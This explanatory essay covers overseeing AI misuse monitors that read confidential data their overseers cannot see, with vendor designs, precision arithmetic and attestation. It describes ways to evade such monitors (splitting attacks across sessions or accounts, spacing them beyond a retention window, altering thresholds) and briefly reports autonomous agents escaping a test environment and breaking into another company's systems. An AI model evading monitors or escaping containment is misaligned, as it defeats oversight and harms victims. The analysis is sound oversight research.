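# Overseeing an AI monitor that reads confidential data its overseers cannot see

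## What an AI monitor does, and what is lost when nobody may check its inputs

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads a stream of data and flags items that may show misuse or danger. The stream can be people's conversations with a chatbot, messages on a chat service, or the commands an AI agent runs on somebody's computer. Many monitors guard another AI model, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the first model's internal states while it generates output. Either kind typically produces a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

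People ordinarily check an AI monitor by reading some of what it reads, but sometimes they are not allowed to. Suppose a bank buys access to an AI company's model, and its clerks use the model to draft letters and go through customer accounts. The bank is the data holder. The AI company is the operator, since it builds and runs the monitor that reads the bank's sessions. An overseer is anyone charged with checking the monitor, such as the AI company's own safety staff, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. The person screened is whoever's conduct the monitor judges, in this case the clerk. Sealed data is data that the monitor reads but its overseers are not allowed to. An alert record is what the monitor passes on when it flags something, and it may contain a great deal of the session or almost none of it.

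The bank wants its customers' affairs kept private, and the operator wants to catch misuse without losing the bank's business. The clerk has the most to lose from a wrong flag and probably had no say in the arrangements.

### Why overseers may not read the data

The most common reason overseers cannot check a monitor's inputs is a contract or a privacy law. A provider may promise zero data retention, meaning that it will not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them, which leaves an auditor nothing to examine. Data protection law can also restrict the auditor directly. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the European Union's GDPR requires measures that process personal data, including audits, to be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate". Hardware increasingly enforces such promises through confidential computing, in which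 an isolated area of the processor keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, observe that a provider who can see nothing derived from a user's prompts has trouble meeting its responsibilities to monitor safety and investigate failures.

The second reason is legal privilege. When a law firm uses a model to prepare a client's defence, the session contains communications that the other side is not entitled to see. In some legal systems, showing them to an outsider can forfeit that protection, so an auditor who reads the session may harm the client.

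An intelligence agency may run a model on classified files that the operator's engineers have no clearance to read. State secrecy can also limit the statistics a company publishes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports the number of US national security requests it received in 2024 only as "0-99", and it publishes that range after a year's delay.

Lastly, some material is illegal to possess. In many countries, an auditor who checked a detector of child sexual abuse images by looking through 500 of its flags would be committing a crime. The European Union has allowed messaging services to scan private messages for such material under a temporary exemption from its privacy rules, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews how the exemption has worked. Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*,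 a critique by an opponent of the scanning, quotes the Commission as conceding that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether it is proportionate.

Who can permit access depends on why the data is restricted. A bank can let an auditor see its data, subject to its duties to its customers. A client can waive legal privilege, and a state can give an inspector security clearance. For illegal images, no private party's consent is enough, and only a body authorised by law may view them.

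### An ordinary audit, step by step

An auditor who may read everything draws a random sample of sessions, reads them, and labels each one harmful or harmless under the operator's policy. The auditor then compares those labels with the monitor's verdicts. Where the two disagree, the auditor goes back to the session, tries to work out why, and gives the engineers corrected examples for retraining the monitor.

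*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that guard Claude against attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from real Claude.ai traffic, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives refusal rates from the first week of live use. Software can also count refusals in conversations that nobody may read. But a reviewer who may read those 19 conversations can find out in a morning how many of the refusals were mistakes, and overseers lose that check when the conversations are sealed.

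When the data is sealed, a program can still pick sessions at random without showing them to anyone, but the overseer has to trust that it picked from the whole stream. Nobody can read the sampled sessions, so humans cannot label them. A second AI model could do the labelling, but then somebody has to check that model on the same sealed data. The comparison is only arithmetic and can run anywhere, provided labels exist.

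The loss that is easiest to underrate is the ability to study mistakes. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) list six tasks for which engineers normally look at raw data, including checking that random examples look right, examining misclassified ones, finding out why a model does badly on one group of users, and labelling. They simulated a phone keyboard whose software wrongly joined the first two words of some sentences. An engineer can see from a spike in unknown words that something has broken, but not what. Reading the data would reveal the cause as soon as the engineer saw "good day" filed as a single word.

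Augenstein and colleagues got around this by training a text generator on the private data and reading its output instead. They trained it under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a result. The method exposed the bug, because the most common made-up "words" in the output included "i have" and "i am". But that bug affected a great many sentences. A monitor's worst mistakes may be ten missed sessions in a million, and a method designed to hide the influence of single users will probably hide those too. The researchers also say that generating examples good enough for labelling needs much higher fidelity.

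The monitor can still be retrained, since the training code can run where the data is stored. But the right answers to train it on are missing, and nobody can look at the data afterwards to check whether retraining fixed the problem.

An overseer who cannot read the monitor's inputs has four tasks, which reading used to accomplish more or less at once. The first is to establish which monitor ran and on what data. The other tasks depend on this one, because an error rate measured on one version of a monitor is no evidence about a different version substituted for it. The second is to measure the monitor's errors. The third is to search for its weaknesses, because people trying to evade it take care to make their sessions differ from the average one, and a random sample will seldom contain their tricks. The fourth is to get both the monitor's wrong decisions and the monitor itself corrected.

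### A million sessions a month

Three numbers describe a monitor's errors. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a month, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each month, the monitor flags 90 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%, with about eleven false alarms for every correct flag.

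Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, and the monitor isn't a poor one. It is 900 times likelier to flag a given harmful session than a given harmless one. But the harmless sessions outnumber the harmful by 9,999 to 1, and 9,999 divided by 900 is about eleven. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula, in which π is the share of all items that are harmful and FPR the false positive rate:

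precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Better recall would hardly raise precision, which would be 9% even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to 47%. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about detecting computer intrusions, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts.

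Precision also moves when the monitor stays exactly the same and only the amount of misuse changes:

| Harmful sessions per million | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

An overseer who cannot see the data does not know which row applies. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar table for attempted frauds. It notes that base rates are rarely known exactly and recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates.

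Laboratory tests tend to hide this. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the monitor in the example would flag 900 of the harmful items and 1 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on such a balanced set overstates what moderators will meet in practice. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items. In their own experiment, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it gave a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117. To estimate a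 monitor's precision, an overseer would therefore need to know both how much misuse there is and what the harmless traffic looks like, and the overseer can see neither.

Low precision matters more when data is confidential, because each flag is a reason to open private records. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a pipeline for cloud services that would keep and inspect logs only after a "high-precision qualifier" points to misuse. In the example, a rule that opened every flagged session would expose about 1,000 innocent sessions a month to find 90 that involve misuse.

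An overseer who sees only the count of flags could not tell the monitor from a program that flags 1,090 sessions at random every month. That program would catch, on average, one harmful session every nine months. The count does limit false alarms, since 1,090 flags cannot include more than 1,090 harmless sessions, so the false positive rate is at most 0.11%. But the overseer can learn almost nothing from the count about recall, even though the monitor's purpose is to catch harmful sessions.

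Changes in the count are no easier to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. Anthropic (2026) gives figures of 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Misuse may have grown about sixteenfold in a year, but the increase could also reflect better detection, more false alarms or wider grounds for bans. The 2025 page ties enforcement to the Usage Policy alone, while the later pages add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The number of pieces of content that the company reported to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material, rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. The page for the first half mentions only hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known images, and the page for the second half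 adds detection classifiers. The classifiers probably account for part of the rise, but the totals are not enough to work out how much. Banned users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and won 1,700. This is some evidence about false alarms but none about missed harm, because users whose misuse goes undetected have no ban to appeal.

### Secret data and secret models

Most writing on what auditors need to see deals with cases where the secret is the model rather than the data it reads. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs, send them to the system and observe the outputs, but cannot see inside it. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least this much, partly because it exposes neither trade secrets nor private data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also call for white-box access, which covers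 the model's weights and internal states, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and details of deployment. They argue that black-box results depend on which inputs the evaluator happened to think of, and that an auditor restricted to black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the system around it.

Black-box and white-box access both help an overseer of sealed data, but neither replaces the data. The overseer can still run black-box tests by writing the inputs, and these show what the monitor does with those inputs. White-box access shows how the monitor computes its scores. But recall depends on both the monitor and its traffic, so an overseer who had every weight would still not know whether the monitor catches 90 of the month's 100 harmful sessions or nine. An auditor who could read the traffic could measure the monitor's errors by comparing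 its verdicts with the traffic, even if everything else about the monitor were secret.

Audit rules sometimes depend on readable records. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as their case study, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the city's rules, auditors must use historical data from the tool's actual use. They may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

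Experiments can partly settle how well test data stands in for real data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-offs between access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own detector. More queries helped auditors estimate a classifier's bias, while access to internals rarely did. But when a developer passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at detecting the swap, however many queries it made. That result matters for establishing what ran. Their work on lying language models is more worrying for measuring errors. Detectors with full access and the most data averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. An overseer who tests a monitor on made-up examples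 and assumes that the score will hold for confidential traffic takes a similar risk.

Sealing the data also removes part of the advantage that internal auditors usually have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) ranks internal teams highest for technical access and adds that external researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss. When the data is sealed, the operator's own engineers can know everything about the monitor but be unable to read any session.

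The remedies for secret models mostly depend on the company's permission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits built on "deep, secure access to non-public information", such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. A few auditors would see some of this information on site, under a nondisclosure agreement. Companies can choose to grant little access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues, consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact whatever was not public. OpenAI could have allowed more access, but an AI company cannot waive the confidentiality of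 a bank's customers, because the information is not its own.

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one party requires and what the other wants to keep private. Their model has two parties, the model's owner and the evaluator. A monitor on sealed data adds a third, the data holder, who wants to keep private exactly what the evaluator needs to measure errors. The problem between owner and evaluator also remains. An owner may want to conceal which version of a model is running, and has a commercial motive to show evaluators one version and customers another. It also has a legitimate reason to keep the details of its safeguards private, since people who know how a safeguard works can get round it more easily. An outside auditor of the bank's sessions may therefore need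 the AI company's consent to examine the monitor and the bank's consent to examine what it read, and either can refuse.

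## Monitors now in use on data their makers' staff cannot read

Alongside zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that its staff cannot review their content and that it will not train on enterprise data unless the customer agrees (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automatic filters still read each exchange as it happens, but they cannot compare it with earlier exchanges because those are not kept.

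Some misuse shows up only when several requests are compared. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Misuse of stolen passwords and access keys is even harder to detect, since the thief's requests can look like the employee's ordinary work.

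AI agents make the problem worse because one job can run across many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

To catch any of this, a monitor has to keep some information about earlier sessions, as the industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The obvious choice is to keep the text itself, and for much of 2026 the AI companies and their customers argued about who should store it.

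### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

At first, Anthropic kept the text itself. From 9 June 2026, it retained all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled path, for example after the automated systems had flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required it to be kept. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy let it keep flagged content for up to two years.

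When the monitor flagged a session, somebody at Anthropic could open it and find out whether the flag was right, which was a large advantage for overseers.

Many customers could not let an AI company store and review their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a bank that takes on another "trusted data vendor" has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing data. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules exclude an AI company's reviewers. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles and would have had to expose them.

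The rule also caused trouble on Amazon Bedrock, where customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rent models from several makers. They had to turn on data retention before they could use the new models. On 12 June, three days after the rule took effect, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) warned teams that had enabled data sharing for a whole account to restore the zero-retention setting themselves. It also reported that Anthropic had signalled that such terms would become standard.

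In August, Anthropic was still defending the rule. In a risk report that Axios quotes, the company predicted that retention would be unpopular and might cost it business, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic apparently had no argument for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company asked only for storage "for a meaningful period of time".

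On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement and promised eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 until the replacement was ready. On Bedrock, that promise runs to 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. So for some of its largest customers, Anthropic seems to have waived the retention it had just called essential. That may have been a reasonable way to keep them, but it suggests that commercial pressure strongly influenced the policy.

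### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own design, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. If the clerk at the bank uses an OpenAI model under this system, the model has to read the clerk's prompt to answer it, but the prompt and response then stay on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which the text sits on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and that OpenAI's staff do not have.

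Automated software reads the clerk's exchanges together with related ones and looks for patterns. If it finds one, it sends the bank the full alert and sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity, with no customer content. OpenAI's staff cannot open the session even then, but OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records and may choose to share content with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation.

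A category and a severity are weak evidence for such a decision. A signal of "cyberattack, high" would look the same whether an intruder was using the bank's account or the bank's own security team was attacking its systems as an authorised test. OpenAI's staff can tell these apart only by asking the bank.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers include Microsoft and Databricks, a data company. OpenAI planned to start the wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Private Safety Processing is only for eligible business customers. Free and personal paid ChatGPT plans never had zero data retention, and their settings don't change.

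### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement for the 30-day rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, went into public beta in November 2026. It also moves the stored text to the customer, so the bank's prompts and responses go into the bank's own cloud storage, under its encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.

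Automated systems then scan a rolling window of the bank's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find something, they write an alert record. Anthropic calls this record a "Safety Case", which is confusing because elsewhere in the field the term means a written argument that a system is safe. The bank's security team collects the record from cloud storage or through a programming interface. It contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to check the bank's own logs to see what the clerk typed.

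Anthropic writes that flags "go directly to the customer" and that no review by its employees is required. Its announcement does not mention Anthropic receiving anything like the category and severity that OpenAI gets. Anthropic may receive nothing, or it may receive a count or notice that it has not described. If it receives nothing, it could not tell if one customer had generated 400 alerts in a week.

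The protections are also optional. Customers can separately turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. If a bank moved its logs to its own storage but did not turn on fully automated review, the provider's staff could presumably still review them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and for moving the data. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks organisations to apply so that the company can confirm they are eligible.

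On Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The monitor maker's staff can therefore neither read the data nor run the software that reads it. If Amazon ran an outdated version of the monitor by mistake, Anthropic would need some way to find out.

### What the two designs share

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
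|---|---|---|
| What the software reads | Prompts and responses from related interactions | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
| Where the text is stored | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers (in development) | Customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it turns this on |
| Who runs the monitor | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google |
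| What the customer receives | The full alert | An alert record without prompts or responses |
| What the AI company receives | Category and severity | Nothing that Anthropic has described |
| Who reviews the alert | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, under fully automated review |
| Who can act on it | OpenAI can enforce; the customer can investigate | The customer; Anthropic's role is not stated |
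| Stage | Preview in August 2026, rollout planned for September | Public beta in November 2026 |

Both companies promise that their employees cannot see the data, but software that each company wrote still has to decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describing the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". The customer's keys therefore protect the text from people who have only the encrypted files, but not from the monitor, which needs it in readable form. The customer has to trust that the monitor passes on nothing more than it should, though special hardware can supply some evidence about that.

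"Zero retention" also covers less than the name implies. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether it extends to metadata, telemetry and safety signals. Under both new designs, the customer keeps the text for a while, whereas under the older form of ZDR there might have been no stored copy unless the customer made one. A stored copy can be stolen, and a court can demand it. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. As of early September, neither company had addressed whether a court could demand a customer's stored logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

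Published accounts disagree about how long Anthropic's customers must keep the text. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the same 30 days as before, while The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers store it "under their own retention policies". Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window without giving its length. Help Net Security notes that the length matters to anyone working out what an attacker could hide by spacing out activity. Suppose an attack takes five sessions, spaced ten days apart. A 30-day window would hold three of the five at once, but a seven-day window would never hold more than one, so the monitor would again be judging each session on its own.

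The two announcements also don't explain whether the software can compare one customer's sessions with another's. If each bank's logs stay encrypted under its own keys, an attacker who splits a job between stolen accounts at two banks might escape a monitor that would have caught the same job at one bank. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could in principle have looked at both banks' logs, at least if the banks had bought access from it directly.

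The most serious gap for an overseer is the lack of information about the monitors' errors. The two announcements give no recall, false positive rate or alert threshold. As of early September, neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe, or published an independent audit of its design. Pogorelec's report on the November beta describes what an alert record leaves out, but gives no error rates, window length or outside audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to keep thresholds from attackers, but publishing an estimate of recall and how they arrived at it would probably not help anyone evade the monitor much.

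Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. In the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and related technologies can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a customer who is satisfied with one version of the monitor has learned little about the next.

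### The exception for suspected child abuse images

Provider staff do still review flagged content when it appears to be child sexual abuse material, which US law requires AI companies to report. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as such for manual review and reporting, even for customers with ZDR. Under a similar rule for Bedrock, AWS may block the request, store the flagged input or output, review it solely to determine whether it is abuse material, and report it to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

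The exception lets a person look at the content and judge whether the flag was right, which the provider cannot do anywhere else in these systems. OpenAI can therefore learn how many of its image flags are mistaken, but these reviews cannot show how many images its systems missed. A wrong flag can also expose private data. If a hospital submits a clinical photograph of a child and the classifier wrongly flags it, someone at the AI company may see the patient's photograph.

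The exception also shows that staff access under ZDR depends partly on policy and law. A provider that can set aside one category of image for its staff could presumably do the same for other categories if a legislature required it, at least while the content passes through its own machines.

### Customers who judge alerts about themselves

For everything else, the customer's own staff decide whether an alert was right. How well that works depends mostly on who the wrongdoer is.

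If an outsider has stolen the bank's credentials, the bank is the victim and badly wants to know. If a clerk is using the model to defraud account holders, the bank probably still wants to know, though confirming the fraud might oblige it to tell regulators and customers. If the bank's AI agent has broken into another company's database, confirming the alert means admitting liability, and somebody on the security team may prefer to conclude that the agent was running a test. The worst case is a customer that is itself the attacker, such as a front company set up to buy access. The alert then goes to the people it is about, who learn that the monitor has detected them and could keep changing their methods until the alerts stop.

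A bad-faith customer would be hard to tell from an honest one. In the earlier example of a million sessions a month, about 1,000 of the 1,090 flags were false alarms. A customer with traffic like that could dismiss every flag, including the 90 real cases, and be right 92% of the time. An outsider who saw only the verdicts would have little reason to object.

OpenAI's design limits this somewhat. A customer cannot hide an alert's existence, because OpenAI also receives its category and severity, and OpenAI can act against the account without the customer's agreement. But the customer chooses any evidence that OpenAI sees afterwards. AWS has a cruder check on Bedrock: when its systems identify a potential violation, AWS may ask the customer about it by email and may suspend a customer who does not reply, though this does not penalise a false answer. Anthropic's announcement describes no such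 check.

The companies and their customers still have a serious case for the arrangement. Large firms already watch their own staff for misconduct, and the people who do this are trained and cleared to read the material. They also know things that an AI company's reviewer would not, such as whether the firm had authorised an attack on its own systems that week. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, approved of the division of labour: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Help Net Security cautions that these were large, self-selected buyers, and that they now have to staff an alert queue. A regional bank with two security employees may find that much harder than Wells Fargo does.

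Customers who refused Anthropic's original 30-day rule went without Fable 5, and some presumably used another model under ordinary ZDR, where nobody monitored activity across sessions. A monitor whose alerts go to an interested party is an improvement on that, at least against thieves and rogue employees. It is a much weaker safeguard against a dishonest customer, whom the 30-day rule was better suited to catching.

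Gogia argues in CBINEWS that ZDR has moved the burden of investigation to the customer. The bank's reviewers therefore learn which flags were right, which the monitor's engineers would need to know to measure its precision. Neither company's announcement requires customers to share those findings. OpenAI invites customers to share content when they want to contest a decision, so it will tend to hear about false alarms that customers care enough to contest. It is unlikely to hear about correct alerts that customers wrongly dismissed.

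## Proving that the approved monitor is the one running

The monitor's engineers can learn little from customers' findings about flags unless the engineers know which version of the monitor raised those flags. Amazon runs the monitor on Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic or a regulator could ask Amazon which version it was running. Amazon would probably answer truthfully as far as it knew, but a company can load the wrong file without noticing, and an overseer sometimes has to allow for the possibility that a company loaded the wrong file on purpose.

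Confidential computing offers better evidence than the company's word. The processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to extract.

### How the check works

On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges can read everything in memory, including the clerk's session while the monitor processes it. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts that memory with keys that stay inside the chip. Recent Intel and AMD server chips can protect a whole virtual machine this way. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for confidential AI services, explains that a malicious host who copies the machine's memory gets only ciphertext. Large models also need graphics processors, and Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that keeps data encrypted as it moves between the main processor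 and the graphics chip.

As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Suppose the overseer has tested version 7 of the monitor, whose hash begins 3fa9. If an engineer edits one line, the new hash might begin c210.

Before the bank's computer sends any data, it asks the TEE for an attestation and includes a new random number in the request. The processor signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and a public encryption key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The encryption key ties the statement to one environment, because no other machine can decrypt what the bank encrypts with it.

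The bank's computer then checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the hash is on a list of approved versions. Customers of Phala, a company that sells confidential AI services, run this check on their own machines, according to Phala's *Private Inference*, so they don't have to rely on Phala's assurances.

The bank's key server releases the key to the stored sessions only after these checks succeed. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a setup of this kind, in which software must pass attestation before it can obtain a decryption key. If the operator had quietly replaced version 7, the new version's hash would not be on the list, so it would not get the key and could not read the sessions. The substitution would look like a breakdown, and somebody would investigate.

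These protections slow the model fairly little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, shrinking as the inputs grew. On ordinary processors, throughput fell by under 10% and delay rose by up to 20%. *OpenPcc* found that, with a small Llama model, its own checks added a single-digit percentage of the time the graphics chip spends on a request, on top of the hardware's overhead. It stores and reuses signed attestations, which reduces the time they add to a few milliseconds per request but means the client relies on a slightly out-of-date statement.

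Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is far slower. THOR, a system that runs a language model on data that stays encrypted, produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a text monitor would need 25 minutes per session to write a 300-token explanation of its verdict.

### Connecting a hash to code that somebody has read

A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. An overseer who has read the monitor's source code still needs to know that this code produced the program with the approved hash. This is normally hard to check because compiling the same source twice can give different files, for instance if the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file. Without one, an operator could publish harmless source code and run a different program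 under the same version number.

A monitor consists mostly of weights rather than source code. Its behaviour depends on these millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can read like a program, and retraining a model seldom reproduces them exactly. The hash connects the running monitor to test results. If an auditor measured the errors of a weights file, a matching hash shows that the same file is now screening the bank's sessions. The operator can keep the weights secret, since the hash reveals practically nothing about them.

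The measurement must also cover everything else that affects a verdict, such as the threshold, a text monitor's instructions and any list of exempt accounts. If the program loads its threshold from a settings file after the hardware has measured the program, somebody could raise the threshold until the monitor flags nothing, and the attestation would still pass. The security firm Trail of Bits found a similar weakness when it audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, a confidential service that summarises messages. The software read some settings after measurement, and an insider could have used them to insert code. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the weakness.

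An operator could still prepare a special version of the monitor for one customer. A public transparency log makes that difficult to hide. The operator records the hash of every release in the log, and nobody can delete or alter an entry without leaving evidence. The log combines its entries in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single top hash depends on the whole log. Anyone who has the top hash can confirm that a given version is among a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. But the operator might show the bank one log and everybody else another, so outsiders need to compare the top hashes they receive.

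Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone, relies on the user's device to enforce the log. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest "to running publicly listed software". Apple could still list a bad version, but the listing would be public, so researchers could find it if they looked.

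Someone has to read the code that an attestation covers, even when the attestation is accurate. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* rated several providers of confidential AI services. One of them, RedPill, ran every model it offered under the Phala name on development software that let the operator log in to the machine. The measured startup script included that access, so the attestation was accurate and the hardware worked correctly. No check by a customer's software could have fixed the problem, because the setup the operator had declared was itself unsafe.

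### What outsiders can inspect in the deployed systems

Apple has opened more of its system to inspection than most. It publishes the software images that its servers run, source code for some security-critical parts, and tools that let researchers run the software themselves. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any privileged interface that would let Apple's engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and any way to load extra software while the system runs. Those rules would suit a data holder very well, but they would leave a monitor's engineers with few ways to investigate a fault.

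*OpenPcc* points out two weaknesses in Apple's system. Outsiders can inspect the published images but cannot rebuild them, because much of the source code and the build process remains private. Apple also makes the chips, runs the servers and vouches for both, so a customer who distrusts Apple has no independent assurance about either. Apple's new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and Nvidia chips, as Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports Apple's assurances, but anyone checking the system now has to consider Nvidia's hardware as well as Apple's.

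Researchers have found flaws in Apple's system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one, a path traversal, which lets a crafted file name reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Apple paid the researcher $150,000. Such flaws are probably easier to find when the software is public, so a published flaw is weak evidence that a system is less secure than one whose code no outsider has seen.

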